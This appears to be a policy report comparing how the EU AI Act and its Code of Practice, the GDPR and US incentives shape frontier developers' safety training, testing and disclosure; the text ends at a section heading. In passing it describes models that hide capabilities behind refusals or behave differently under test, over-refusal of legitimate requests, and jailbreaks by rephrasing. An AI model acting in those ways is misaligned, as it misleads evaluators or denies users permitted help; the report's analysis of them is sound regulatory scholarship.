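# Does regulatory jurisdiction shape the safety practices of frontier AI developers? The EU AI Act, the GDPR and US commercial incentives compared

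## What would it mean for a jurisdiction to shape a model's safety?

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Most of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, are based in the United States and sell access to their models across much of the world. The same model can write software, explain a medical result, plan a holiday or help someone write malware. Developers therefore train their models to refuse some requests, test them for dangerous abilities, guard them against theft, monitor how people use them, and decide when and to whom to release them. "Safety practice" covers all of this work.

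Governments have begun to regulate model safety, and their rules differ. The European Union's AI Act is a product-safety law for AI, with special duties for companies that provide general-purpose models. The EU's older General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs what organisations may do with personal data, including the personal data in training sets and chatbot conversations. The United States has no single federal AI statute. Developers there face state laws, lawsuits and changing presidential orders, along with strong pressure from customers, investors and rivals. It is an open question whether these differences change what developers do.

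The main dates run from 2018 to the end of 2026:

- May 2018: the GDPR starts to apply.
- April 2021: the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes the AI Act. Lawmakers add the rules for general-purpose models to the draft in 2023.
- July 2023: seven American companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, promise the White House that they will have insiders and outsiders test their models before release. In October President Biden signs an executive order on AI safety, which President Trump revokes in January 2025.
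- August 2024: the AI Act enters into force, with most of its duties still to come.
- July 2025: a voluntary Code of Practice appears, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the Act.
- 2 August 2025: the duties on providers of general-purpose models begin.
- December 2025: President Trump signs an order that directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws.
- 27 July 2026: an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, enters into force. It postpones the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as recruitment software, to December 2027 and August 2028, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).
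- 2 August 2026: the Commission gains the power to fine providers of general-purpose models. It can also evaluate their models and restrict access to the market, as Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reported.
- 24 August 2026: the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these providers, sends its first formal requests for information, by the dating of Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.
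- 2 December 2026: an EU ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images starts to apply, as The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) records.

The long gap between the first draft of the rules for AI models and the first possible fine complicates any before-and-after comparison. A company may change its conduct when it first expects a rule, when the rule begins to apply, or only once it can be fined for breaking it.

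### Where a rule can act on a model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, divides the development of a general-purpose AI system into six overlapping stages. A law could act at any stage, with different consequences for safety at each.

To build a model, developers and data workers first gather text, images and other material from across the internet. They then clean and filter it, which can remove private details, copyrighted works and dangerous technical knowledge. Privacy and copyright rules apply at this stage, before a model exists, and can affect safety even when lawmakers had other aims. For example, removing a person's home address from the training data prevents the model from memorizing and revealing it.

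The main training run, or pre-training, comes next. For weeks or months, tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips process the data, and the training software adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. This produces a base model with broad knowledge and few restraints. The AI Act relies partly on this stage to determine which models carry extra duties. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that a model is presumed to have systemic risk, the Act's term for the large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause, if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations (ten million billion billion).

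After pre-training, developers refine the base model, partly through safety fine-tuning, which changes how the model responds to requests. They alternate fine-tuning with tests until the results meet their specifications. A law might require particular tests or outside testers, or set a level of risk above which a developer may not proceed. Such rules would be limited by the weaknesses of the tests. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, test results before release do not reliably predict how a system performs in real use, and models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed.

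Developers then build the model into a product. ChatGPT, for instance, combines several models with a chat interface, web access and content processing. Many products also include a filter that blocks harmful requests or answers. A company could set the filter differently for France and Texas without changing the model's weights.

A developer can keep a model for its own staff, sell access online, or publish the weights for anyone to download, which cannot be undone. A rule can delay a launch, keep a product out of a region or require phased access. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin's summary of the EU's Code lists phased access, starting with registered users, among the safeguards for developers to consider. After release, the developer can watch for misuse, fix faults and report incidents. It also decides how much to disclose about its tests and safeguards, unless the law specifies this.

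A rule that applies when a model is released can also govern how the model was trained. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Yet once a model qualifies as general-purpose, the duties apply from the start of pre-training through every later phase, including changes after release, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. The most natural way to reconcile these provisions is that a company must account for how it made a model once it places that model on the EU market. Lawyers have not settled how far the Act covers models that a developer uses only internally.

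Developers also combine safeguards from several stages so that one failure does less damage. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described this strategy, known as defence-in-depth, in its second update of that year. Combining safeguards makes the effect of a law harder to trace. When a chatbot declines a request, the user cannot tell whether the training data, the fine-tuning or a separate filter caused the refusal.

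### How safety fine-tuning works

Suppose a user asks a base model how to make a nerve agent at home. The model has learned to continue text, so it may follow the question with whatever recipe its training data makes likely. To change that, developers first use supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate examples of good answers, some of them refusals.

Next, the model produces several answers to the same request and people compare them. One answer lists ingredients, another refuses in a single line, and a third refuses and tells the user where to get help after an accidental exposure. Raters might put the third answer first and the list of ingredients last. The developer uses many such comparisons to train a second model to score answers by predicting the raters' preferences. The main model then generates new answers, the second model scores them, and the training software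 adjusts the main model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

Human ratings are slow and costly, so developers also use AI models as raters. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, pioneered a version based on a written set of principles, which it calls a constitution. The model drafts an answer, criticises the draft against one of the principles and rewrites it, and the developer trains the model on the rewritten answers. An AI rater then compares pairs of answers using the same principles.

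Both versions depend on instructions about what a good answer is. If raters must mark down every mention of toxic chemicals, the model won't help a hospital toxicologist treat a patient. If the instructions are too loose, it may help a poisoner. A legislator could dictate a line in the principles, or could require the developer to train the model to refuse harmful requests and let the company decide which requests those are. According to Gilbert + Tobin's summary, the EU's Code gives this kind of refusal training as an example of a safeguard.

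Even good fine-tuning does not prevent every harmful answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that attacks on safeguards have become harder, but that users still sometimes obtain harmful answers by rephrasing a request or splitting it into smaller steps. People who download a model's weights can also remove its safeguards more easily than customers who use it through the developer's servers.

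### Which place counts

"Jurisdiction" can refer to where a developer is headquartered, where it sells, or where a user is located. For example, a company in San Francisco that sells a chatbot subscription in Germany is based in one jurisdiction and sells in another.

Its headquarters put it within reach of California's legislature and of American courts and federal agencies. Its sales also make it subject to the AI Act. *Article 2*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, covers anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is established. Only the European Commission, not a German regulator, can enforce the Act's duties on the model.

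The user's location matters most for the GDPR. Under its *CHAPTER I General provisions*, a company with no office in the EU must follow the regulation when it offers goods or services to people in the EU and processes their data for that purpose, or when it monitors their behaviour there. The rule applies to anyone physically in the EU, regardless of nationality or residence, as the lawyer Thomas Helbing explains in *Territorial Scope (Article 3 GDPR)*. An American tourist who signs up in Berlin is therefore protected, while a German who signs up on holiday in New York is not covered by this rule. If the company opens an office in Dublin, the German may be covered too, because the GDPR also applies to data processing in the context of an EU office's activities, wherever the servers are.

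The AI Act can also apply based on where a system's output is used. For example, a consultancy in Chicago might run an AI system on American servers and send the result to a client for use in Frankfurt. Even if neither the consultancy nor the system's provider has an office in Europe, the Act covers both because the output is used in the EU.

These distinctions limit what a comparison of "European" and "American" developers can show. Mistral, in Paris, and OpenAI, in San Francisco, owe the same duties under the AI Act for comparable models on the EU market. A difference between the two companies could therefore reflect their home investors, their size or their founders' views, but not the Act's text. Comparing what one developer offers in two regions comes closer to measuring the effect of local rules. However, a company may find it cheaper to follow EU rules everywhere, a pattern that scholars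 call the Brussels effect. The comparison would then show no difference, even though the rules had changed the product in both regions.

### Paperwork, practice and behaviour

A developer's safety framework sets out which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. A system card reports the tests and safeguards of one model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts twelve companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025. This count covers only documents, and a company can publish or revise one without changing anything else it does.

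A developer might add to its safety framework a promise to test whether each new model could help someone make biological weapons. If its staff already ran those tests, the promise only records what they were doing. If the developer now hires outside biologists and delays a launch until the results arrive, its practice has changed, but the model may still pass and answer users exactly as it would have before. The model's behaviour changes only if it responds differently to the same request, perhaps because the biologists found a weakness and the developer retrained the model.

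Some useful changes in a developer's safety practices should leave the model's behaviour unchanged. Better security around a model's weights, for example, can prevent theft without affecting the model's answers, so a study of chatbot replies alone would miss it.

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) addresses the gap between companies' safety documents and their conduct. Companies that sign its safety chapter must review their frameworks at least every 12 months once a model is on the market, and sooner if they have reason to think something has gone wrong. The review must assess whether the written measures suit the risks and whether the company followed them, including each lapse and the reasons for it. The company also gives the AI Office an unredacted copy of the framework, which may contain more than the public version.

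Documents are the most plentiful evidence available to outsiders, but probably the weakest. The public and policymakers know little about how developers build, safeguard and evaluate most of the leading models, and even less about models that companies don't release. Researchers can test behaviour themselves by sending the same requests to different models or from different countries, although their tests have the same limits as any others.

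### What would have happened anyway

Suppose a town lowers the speed limit on its main road, and the road has fewer crashes the following year. To tell whether the new limit caused the drop, the council would need to know how many crashes there would have been under the old one. That alternative is the counterfactual, and nobody can observe it directly. If the town also built a roundabout that spring, the roundabout is a confounder, another factor that could explain the drop.

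The counterfactual for an AI rule is what a developer would have done without it. In July 2023, for example, seven American companies committed to outside testing, five months before EU lawmakers agreed on the AI Act. If one of them now reports outside tests to the AI Office, the Act may have caused the report without causing the tests.

The models' growing capabilities are a confounder. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* recounts that several developers released models with additional safeguards during 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. The EU's Code and the first duties on general-purpose models arrived in the same year. A researcher comparing 2024 with 2025 would find more safeguards after the rules than before, but could not tell from the dates alone whether the law or the developers' own test results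 had led to the change.

Confounders can also hide an effect. Fast development pressures developers to favour speed over risk management. If a company spent as long on testing in 2026 as in 2024, the rules might still have had an effect, because without them the company might have cut its testing short.

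## What do the EU AI Act and its Code of Practice require of safety training?

The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to look for large-scale dangers and reduce them. The voluntary Code of Practice sets out a procedure for doing so, which lists safety fine-tuning as one of eight examples of a safeguard. None of the Act's duties on general-purpose models specifies which requests a model must refuse. A developer can therefore largely decide how its model answers a question about nerve agents, but it must be able to defend the result to the AI Office.

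### Which models carry the duties

The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that can competently perform many distinct tasks and that other companies can build into their own products. Because the range of a model's abilities is hard to measure, the Commission's guidelines also use 10^23 arithmetic operations in training as a rough marker.

Every provider of a general-purpose model on the EU market must meet the duties in Article 53. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that adapts someone else's model becomes a provider only in exceptional cases. A bank that fine-tunes a purchased model to answer questions about mortgages would normally have none of these duties.

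Article 55 adds duties for a much smaller group, the providers of models with systemic risk. The threshold in the European Commission's *Article 51* is 10^25 training operations, a hundred times the marker for general-purpose models. Ten thousand chips that each complete 400 trillion operations a second would cross it in about 29 days. The Commission has estimated the cost of such a training run at tens of millions and counted only a handful of companies that develop such models.

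A developer whose model crosses the threshold can contest the presumption of systemic risk, but must show from the model's capabilities that it presents no such risk (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The Commission notes that autonomy and access to tools can be decisive for models that run AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. The classification depends on a model's capabilities and impact, so a developer probably couldn't escape Article 55 by training a dangerous model to refuse harmful requests.

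### The duties in Articles 53 and 55

The European Commission's *Article 53* requires every provider to:

- keep technical documentation of the model, including how the provider trained and tested it and what the tests found, and give this to the AI Office on request;
- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits;
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes respecting owners who have opted out of data mining;
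- publish a summary of the content used for training.

Providers of free, open-source models are exempt from the first two duties, unless the model has systemic risk.

These are mostly duties to record and disclose information. The Code covers them in two short chapters, on transparency and copyright. Signatories fill in a standard form for each model, keep it for ten years and have 14 days to answer requests from companies that build on the model, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). In the copyright chapter, signatories also promise technical safeguards that make infringing outputs less likely. A developer might do this by training its model not to recite song lyrics or by filtering them out.

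Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, providers of models with systemic risk must also:

- evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to provoke harmful behaviour;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks in the EU, whether they come from the model's development, release or use;
- track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
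- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

Any legal duty to do safety training has to come from the word "mitigate", because Article 55 does not mention fine-tuning, refusals or filters.

Developers may rely on the Code to show that they meet these duties until the EU has a harmonised standard, a technical standard adopted at the Commission's request. Following such a standard would create a legal presumption of compliance, whereas the Code's opening pages state that adherence to the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. A company that uses neither must show the Commission that it has other adequate means of complying.

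### The Code's procedure for a new model

Thirteen independent experts drafted the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, with contributions from nearly 1,000 participants, including AI developers. Its Safety and Security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Suppose a developer that has signed it is training a model that is unusually good at finding software flaws.

The developer starts with its safety framework, which defines levels of risk, called tiers in the Code, and describes the safeguards each tier would require. The framework also assigns responsibility for managing the risks and sets the points in training at which staff will run quick tests. In it, the developer estimates when it will build a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. The developer must approve the framework at least two weeks before the model goes on the market.

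Next, the developer identifies the risks. It must always consider four:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** the model makes an attack or accident with such materials easier or more damaging.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, for example by automating the search for software flaws.
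- **Harmful manipulation:** the model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of powerful decision-makers.

The developer must also look for other systemic risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code's examples include discrimination, loss of privacy and child sexual abuse material. The developer writes scenarios for each risk it finds. One might describe a criminal gang using the model to break into several hospitals' software at once.

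The developer then analyses each risk by reviewing outside research and past incidents, testing the model, and estimating how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimate can be a number or a word such as "moderate", but the Code is stricter about the tests. Testers must be at least as skilled at drawing out the model's abilities as the attackers in the scenario would be. Where appropriate, they should have access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. The Code suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most tests.

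Qualified outsiders with no financial dependence on the developer must also test the model, with two exceptions. The developer can skip outside testing if it searches early and finds nobody qualified, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty. It can also skip outside testing if the new model is at least as safe as a "safe reference model". The reference can be a model that was on the market before July 2025 and never went through the Code's procedure, provided there is no good reason to think its risks are unacceptable. However, the new model must not score noticeably higher than the reference on relevant benchmarks, so a developer could seldom use this exception for its most capable new model.

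The developer uses the results to decide whether the risks are acceptable. It compares the model with the tiers in its framework and adds a safety margin, since tests can miss abilities and users can get around safeguards. A tier for cyber offence might begin where a model can break into a well-defended network without human help. If the risks are unacceptable, the developer must not proceed as planned. It must restrict or withhold the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

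The developer must also secure the weights, because a thief who copied them could strip out the refusal training. At a minimum, it has to plan for theft by insiders and by outside groups with roughly the capability of ten experienced professionals who have several months and up to €1 million to spend. The measures include encryption, background checks and limits on which staff can reach the weights. These duties end if the developer publishes the weights, and they do not apply to a model that is less capable than one whose weights can already be downloaded.

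The developer must give the AI Office a model report by the time the model goes on the market. In the report, the developer explains why the risks are acceptable and what could invalidate that judgement. The report also includes the test results, any available reports from outside evaluators and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. A developer acting in good faith can send a shorter interim report and deliver the full one up to 15 business days later. Developers must generally update the reports for their most capable models every six months. The procedure does not require the AI Office to approve the model before release.

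After release, the developer monitors the model and reports serious incidents. The deadlines run from the day it learns of the model's involvement:

| Incident | Deadline for the first report |
| --- | --- |
| Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

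If the hospital attack in the scenario happened, the developer would have two days to report it as a serious and irreversible disruption. It would then have to update the AI Office at least every four weeks until it resolved the incident, and send a final report within 60 days of the resolution.

### The passages on model behaviour

The most direct reference to safety training comes in the Code's list of possible safeguards. Its third example is "fine-tuning the model to refuse certain requests or provide unhelpful responses". The list also includes:

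- filtering the training data;
- monitoring and filtering what goes into and comes out of the model;
- giving access in stages, for instance to vetted users first;
- offering other companies tools to reduce the risks;
- techniques that give quantitative guarantees about behaviour;
- techniques that make it safer for AI agents to work alongside one another;
- newer methods, such as ways to make a model's reasoning easier to inspect.

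A signatory can choose which of the eight to use, as long as its safeguards as a whole are appropriate to the risk and robust enough against people who try to defeat them. The Code names two kinds of attack: jailbreaking, where a user words a request to get past the safeguards, and further fine-tuning that removes them.

The model report must also specify how the developer intends the model to behave. This specification covers the principles the model should follow, how it should rank conflicting principles and instructions, the topics on which it should refuse, and the system prompt (the instructions the model receives before a conversation begins). A written set of principles like the one Anthropic uses in training could supply much of this. The AI Office can then compare a model's answers with the developer's stated intentions. But the Code doesn't dictate what those intentions should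 be, so a specification could list three forbidden topics or thirty.

The rules on testing put more pressure on refusal training. The more a developer's case for release depends on its safeguards, the more thoroughly it must test them. For example, testers might disguise a request for working attack code as a scene in a novel and find that the model complies in 30 of 100 attempts. If the developer had argued that the model was safe to release because it refuses such requests, that argument would fail, and the developer could retrain the model, add a filter or limit access. If it had argued instead that the model's code was too poor to help a real attacker, the 30 failures would matter much less. The Code thus makes good refusals most important for the models that could do the most harm.

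A model that refuses to write attack code during a test may look harmless even though it can write it. The Code therefore requires evaluation teams to have enough engineering support to find and fix refusals that hide a model's capabilities. Developers must also describe the limits of their safeguards. The Code gives the example that training a model on examples of bad behaviour may make later cases of that behaviour harder to detect.

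Excessive refusal can also do harm, and one of the Code's introductory recitals favours methods that reduce a danger while preserving useful abilities, such as limiting help with biological weapons without unduly limiting biomedical research. But the Code sets no test for excessive refusal, so it gives little direct protection to a hospital toxicologist whose legitimate questions are refused.

### What the developer decides

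Neither the Act nor the Code sets a required refusal rate. A model's refusal rate alone would be a poor measure of safety, because it can favour a product that gives users more harmful answers. Suppose testers send 1,000 dangerous requests to each of two products. The first has no filter and its model refuses 990 requests, so ten harmful answers reach the user. The second product's model refuses only 900, but a filter blocks 95 of the remaining 100 answers, so five reach the user.

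The developer also chooses its training method. It can use human raters, AI raters or an unpublished technique. Developers can therefore adopt better methods without waiting for lawmakers, but the AI Office cannot find a breach just by checking whether a company used a prescribed method.

The most consequential choice the Code leaves to developers is how much risk to accept. One developer might stop a release if its model could help a biology graduate make a pathogen, while another might stop only if the model could help someone with no training. The Code requires both to define measurable risk tiers, include at least one that the model has not reached, and justify how they use them.

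The Code limits this freedom by defining "appropriate" measures as those that are suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk, and it states that developers will often need at least the state of the art. It defines best practice as what providers of these models accept as working best, and the state of the art as going beyond that. If several developers found a way to make refusals much harder to defeat, a competitor that kept an older method would have more trouble calling its safeguards appropriate. The legal standard can therefore rise as developers improve their methods, without any change to the text.

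### Who signed and when the rules apply

By January 2026, the Code's signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI, along with the European developers Mistral and Aleph Alpha. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta declined to sign, and the Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek had not signed either.

A company that declines the Code is still bound by the Act. Meta, which declined it, must meet the duties in Article 53 for its general-purpose models on the EU market, and those in Article 55 for any with systemic risk, but it has to show compliance in another way. xAI must also show compliance in another way for documentation and copyright. For safety training, xAI has accepted the same text as OpenAI and Anthropic, while Meta can propose a different procedure.

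The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, with special rules for models already on the market, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). Providers of those older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply, as artificialintelligenceact.eu explains. Providers of models released on or after 2 August 2025 had to comply at once, but the Commission could not impose fines until 2 August 2026.

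The Digital Omnibus of July 2026 did not change this timetable. It postponed high-risk rules that concern particular applications more than the safety training of the underlying model, and its main new prohibition is on generating non-consensual intimate images. It left the compute threshold (Article 51), the documentation duties (Article 53) and the fines (Article 101) unchanged. The Commission's consolidated text labels passages that the Omnibus added or amended, and these articles have no such labels.

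### What a breach can cost

The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of a provider's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the limit for providers with a turnover above €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. A start-up with a turnover of €100 million could be fined up to €15 million, which is 15% of its turnover.

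The percentage applies to the preceding year's turnover, so the maximum fine is a smaller share of current turnover for a company that is growing fast. If turnover rose from €5 billion to €15 billion in a year, the maximum would be €150 million, or 1% of the new turnover.

The Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the Act's rules. It can also fine a provider that ignores a request for information or answers it misleadingly, fails to take a measure the Commission has requested, or denies the Commission access to a model for evaluation. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must give the provider its preliminary findings and a chance to respond. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

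Breaking a commitment in the Code is not on this list. A signatory that tested a model for 10 days instead of 20 would risk a fine only if its testing also fell short of Article 55. However, the Commission must take Code commitments into account when it sets the amount of a fine.

### A real constraint or a documentation exercise?

Soon after the Code appeared, CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, described its safety chapter as a minimum standard far beyond the industry's practice at the time. A guest commentary, AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), predicted that the Code would probably move frontier developers towards safer practices. The commentary came out two days after the final text, so it could be based only on the Code's text, not on how companies responded.

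The text gives some support to that prediction. A signatory must write down its limits on risk and may not release a model that exceeds them. It can revise the limits, but it must record what changed and why, and the AI Office sees that record. This makes it harder to relax a standard quietly when a rival launches first.

Outside evaluators provide a check that developers do not fully control. After release, signatories must generally give an adequate number of evaluators free access to their most capable models, including the versions with the fewest safeguards. Signatories may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and they can normally delay publication of the findings by no more than 30 business days. An evaluator who found that a simple trick defeated a model's refusals could soon report this publicly.

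One argument that the Code is mainly a documentation exercise is that developers decide for themselves what risk is unacceptable. A developer that sets a lenient limit can complete every step and still release the model as planned. Much of the procedure also formalises work, such as outside testing, that leading companies had promised or begun before the Code existed.

Public scrutiny is also limited, because signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they can remove sensitive commercial information. The AI Office sees far more, but it needs skilled staff to judge whether a company's safeguards are appropriate, and without close review the reports would constrain developers very little.

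The Code probably affects some safety practices more than others. It is easy to check whether a company reported a theft of its weights within five days or had an outsider test its model. It is much harder to show that a company should have trained its model to refuse one more category of request. The Code is also likely to require more change from developers that did little testing than from those that already tested extensively. Its firmest requirement for safety training is that safeguards withstand attack when the case for releasing a model depends on them. If a model outputs dangerous information after a simple rephrasing, its developer has to strengthen the refusals, rely on another safeguard, or persuade the AI Office that the information would not help anyone do serious harm.

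## What does the GDPR change in how models are trained and what they say?

The GDPR has changed which data developers train on, what people can ask them to remove and how chatbots check a user's age. It has much less effect on whether a model will help someone make a nerve agent, because instructions for making one contain no information about people. The regulation applies to a model only where such information enters the training data, the weights, a conversation or an answer.

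National data-protection authorities enforce the GDPR. They first acted against a chatbot in early 2023, more than two years before the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models began.

### The provisions that reach a language model

Personal data is any information about an identified or identifiable person, and web text such as staff directories, forum posts and court reports is full of it. A company that uses such data needs one of the six legal grounds in the GDPR's Article 6. Developers can't realistically get consent from everyone whose name appears online, so they mostly rely on legitimate interest, which allows a company with a good enough reason to use data without asking for consent. People can object for reasons relating to their own situation, and the company must then stop unless it can show compelling reasons to continue.

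Other provisions concern what a model says. The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate, and people can have false data about themselves corrected or, under certain conditions, erased. These rights are hard to apply to a language model because it has no equivalent of the customer record in which a bank can correct a wrong date of birth. The model produces a date by predicting likely text, and may give a different one when asked again.

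Article 25 requires data protection by design, which means building safeguards into a product from the start. Italy's authority has relied on it to demand age checks.

Fines for breaching the GDPR's main principles or people's rights can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For breaches of Article 25 alone, the limit is €10 million or 2%. The AI Act's limit for general-purpose models is 3%.

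Dangerous uses of a model enter the GDPR analysis at one point, when national authorities weigh a developer's interests against those of the people in its data. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings these authorities together, says in its most detailed guidance on AI models, *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), that they may consider whether the developer has limited uses such as deepfakes, phishing and disinformation. A developer that trains its model to refuse to write phishing emails therefore strengthens its legal case for using personal data. But this is one factor among many, and the examples concern fraud and manipulation but do not include weapons.

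### When a model itself contains personal data

The Irish authority requested the opinion in September 2024. It asked, among other things, whether a model trained on personal data still contains that data after training. If the answer were always no, the GDPR would cover collecting the data and training the model, but not the finished weights.

The European Data Protection Board concluded that whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous depends on the model. Weights hold statistical relationships rather than copies of documents, but researchers have extracted personal data from some models. A model counts as anonymous only if, for every person in the training data, it is insignificantly likely that someone will extract the person's data directly from the model or that a query will produce it, intentionally or not. Authorities have to consider every means that the developer or anyone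 else is reasonably likely to use to obtain the data.

Some models can never count as anonymous, such as one fine-tuned on recordings to imitate a particular person's voice. For the rest, an authority examines how the developer chose its sources, filtered out personal details, trained the model and tested it. Passing a test against one known attack is evidence only of resistance to that attack. The authority may also expect more resistance to attacks from a model that anyone can use than from one that only employees can access.

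This test limits what refusals can achieve. Training a model to decline questions about someone's address, or filtering its answers, makes a query less likely to reveal the address, but the address may remain in the weights. A developer that wants its model to fall outside the GDPR would have to focus on the training data and method.

### The test for using people's data without consent

A developer that relies on legitimate interest has to satisfy three conditions:

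1. Its interest is lawful, clearly stated and real. Developing a chatbot to assist users can qualify.
2. It needs the personal data. If a model trained on less of it, or none, would serve the purpose just as well, the developer fails here.
3. The interests and rights of the people concerned do not outweigh its own.

The third condition leaves the most room for argument. Authorities look at how sensitive the data is, how much of it the developer uses, whether it concerns children, and whether people could reasonably have expected this use. Someone who wrote on a public forum in 2009, for example, might well not have expected their posts to be used to train a chatbot. A sentence in a privacy policy doesn't settle what people could reasonably have expected.

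A developer that would otherwise fail the third condition can add safeguards. The EDPB suggests replacing real names and email addresses in the training set with invented ones, leaving out websites that object to scraping, and waiting between collecting data and using it so that people have time to opt out. It also mentions filters that keep personal data out of answers, and techniques meant to remove or suppress such data after training. Measures that the GDPR already requires don't count as additional safeguards. The suggested measures are optional, so two developers could pass with quite different models.

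If a developer had no valid legal ground for training, an authority can fine it, restrict its use of the data or order it to erase the data concerned. Where erasing part of a dataset isn't possible, the authority can order the deletion of the whole dataset or even the model, provided that this is proportionate. The consequences for later use depend on whether personal data remains in the model:

- If it does and the same developer deploys the model, the original breach may make the deployment unlawful too.
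- If it does and another company deploys the model, that company should have checked where the data came from and whether an authority or court had found a breach.
- If the developer has made the model anonymous and its operation involves no personal data, the GDPR does not apply to that operation, and the earlier breach should not affect it.

The last of these rules gives a developer that has already broken the law a reason to remove personal data from its model. No published decision appears to have found that a frontier model meets the anonymity standard, so the benefit to developers is still theoretical.

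### Italy and ChatGPT

Italy's case against OpenAI lasted three years and led to product changes within a month, but no lasting fine. After a ChatGPT data breach on 20 March 2023, the Garante, Italy's data-protection authority, temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. Security Affairs' *OpenAI reinstates ChatGPT service in Italy after meeting Garante Privacy's demands* (2023) reported that the authority had also tested the chatbot and found false information about people, and objected to answers unsuitable for minors.

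The press release Garante's *ChatGPT* (2023) set out what OpenAI had to do:

- publish a notice that explains how ChatGPT uses personal data, and show it to people in Italy before they sign up;
- stop citing its contract with users as the legal ground for training on their data, and rely on consent or legitimate interest;
- let people have false statements about them corrected, or erased if correction was technically impossible;
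- let non-users object to the use of their data, and users too if it chose legitimate interest;
- ask users' ages immediately, and by 30 September introduce checks to exclude children under 13 and teenagers without parental consent;
- run an information campaign in the Italian media.

ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April with changes that varied in geographic reach. ThePrint reported that they included an age-verification tool for Italy and an objection form for users across the EU, and that the form required detailed personal information and evidence from relevant prompts. According to Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy's Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT*, OpenAI responded to many of the authority's objections with changes that applied across Europe. The Garante's statement, carried by ANSA (2023), said some of the new information was also available outside Europe. None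 of the conditions required OpenAI to retrain its model.

In December 2024 the Garante announced a €15 million fine against OpenAI and ordered a six-month information campaign. It had found that OpenAI did not identify a legal ground before training, informed people poorly, lacked age checks, failed to report the breach to the Garante and never ran the campaign ordered in 2023. The fine was below the €20 million that the GDPR allows for a company of any size.

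The Court of Rome suspended the fine in March 2025, on condition that OpenAI guarantee the full amount. On 18 March 2026 it annulled the whole decision because the Garante was no longer the competent authority (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company with an establishment in the EU deals with one lead authority for processing that affects several member states. The Irish authority had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as such an establishment in February 2024, while the Italian case was pending. The court held that the Garante should then have handed the case to Ireland, even for breaches that had already ended.

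The court did not decide whether OpenAI had broken the law. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) predicts that the Irish authority will take up the allegations. The legal commentary *Establish, Then Escape* questions whether it can, because the conduct took place before OpenAI had an establishment in Ireland. If so, there may be no authority that can punish OpenAI for what it did when it launched ChatGPT.

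The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) reports that no other European authority had published a final decision on that period by March 2026. The commentary nonetheless credits the ban with real results. The evidence is good for the notices, opt-outs and age checks, which OpenAI introduced within weeks as conditions for returning to the market. The evidence is weaker for the commentary's claim that the European investigations helped push OpenAI to establish a presence in the EU, because OpenAI told the Tribunale di Roma that it had created its Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, six days before the ban.

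A ban does not always lead to changes. The Garante blocked the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek in January 2025 (Chiara, 2025), and the block was still in place in March 2026. The block kept the service out of Italy but did not make the model safer for users elsewhere.

### Meta and X in Ireland, and the Cologne ruling

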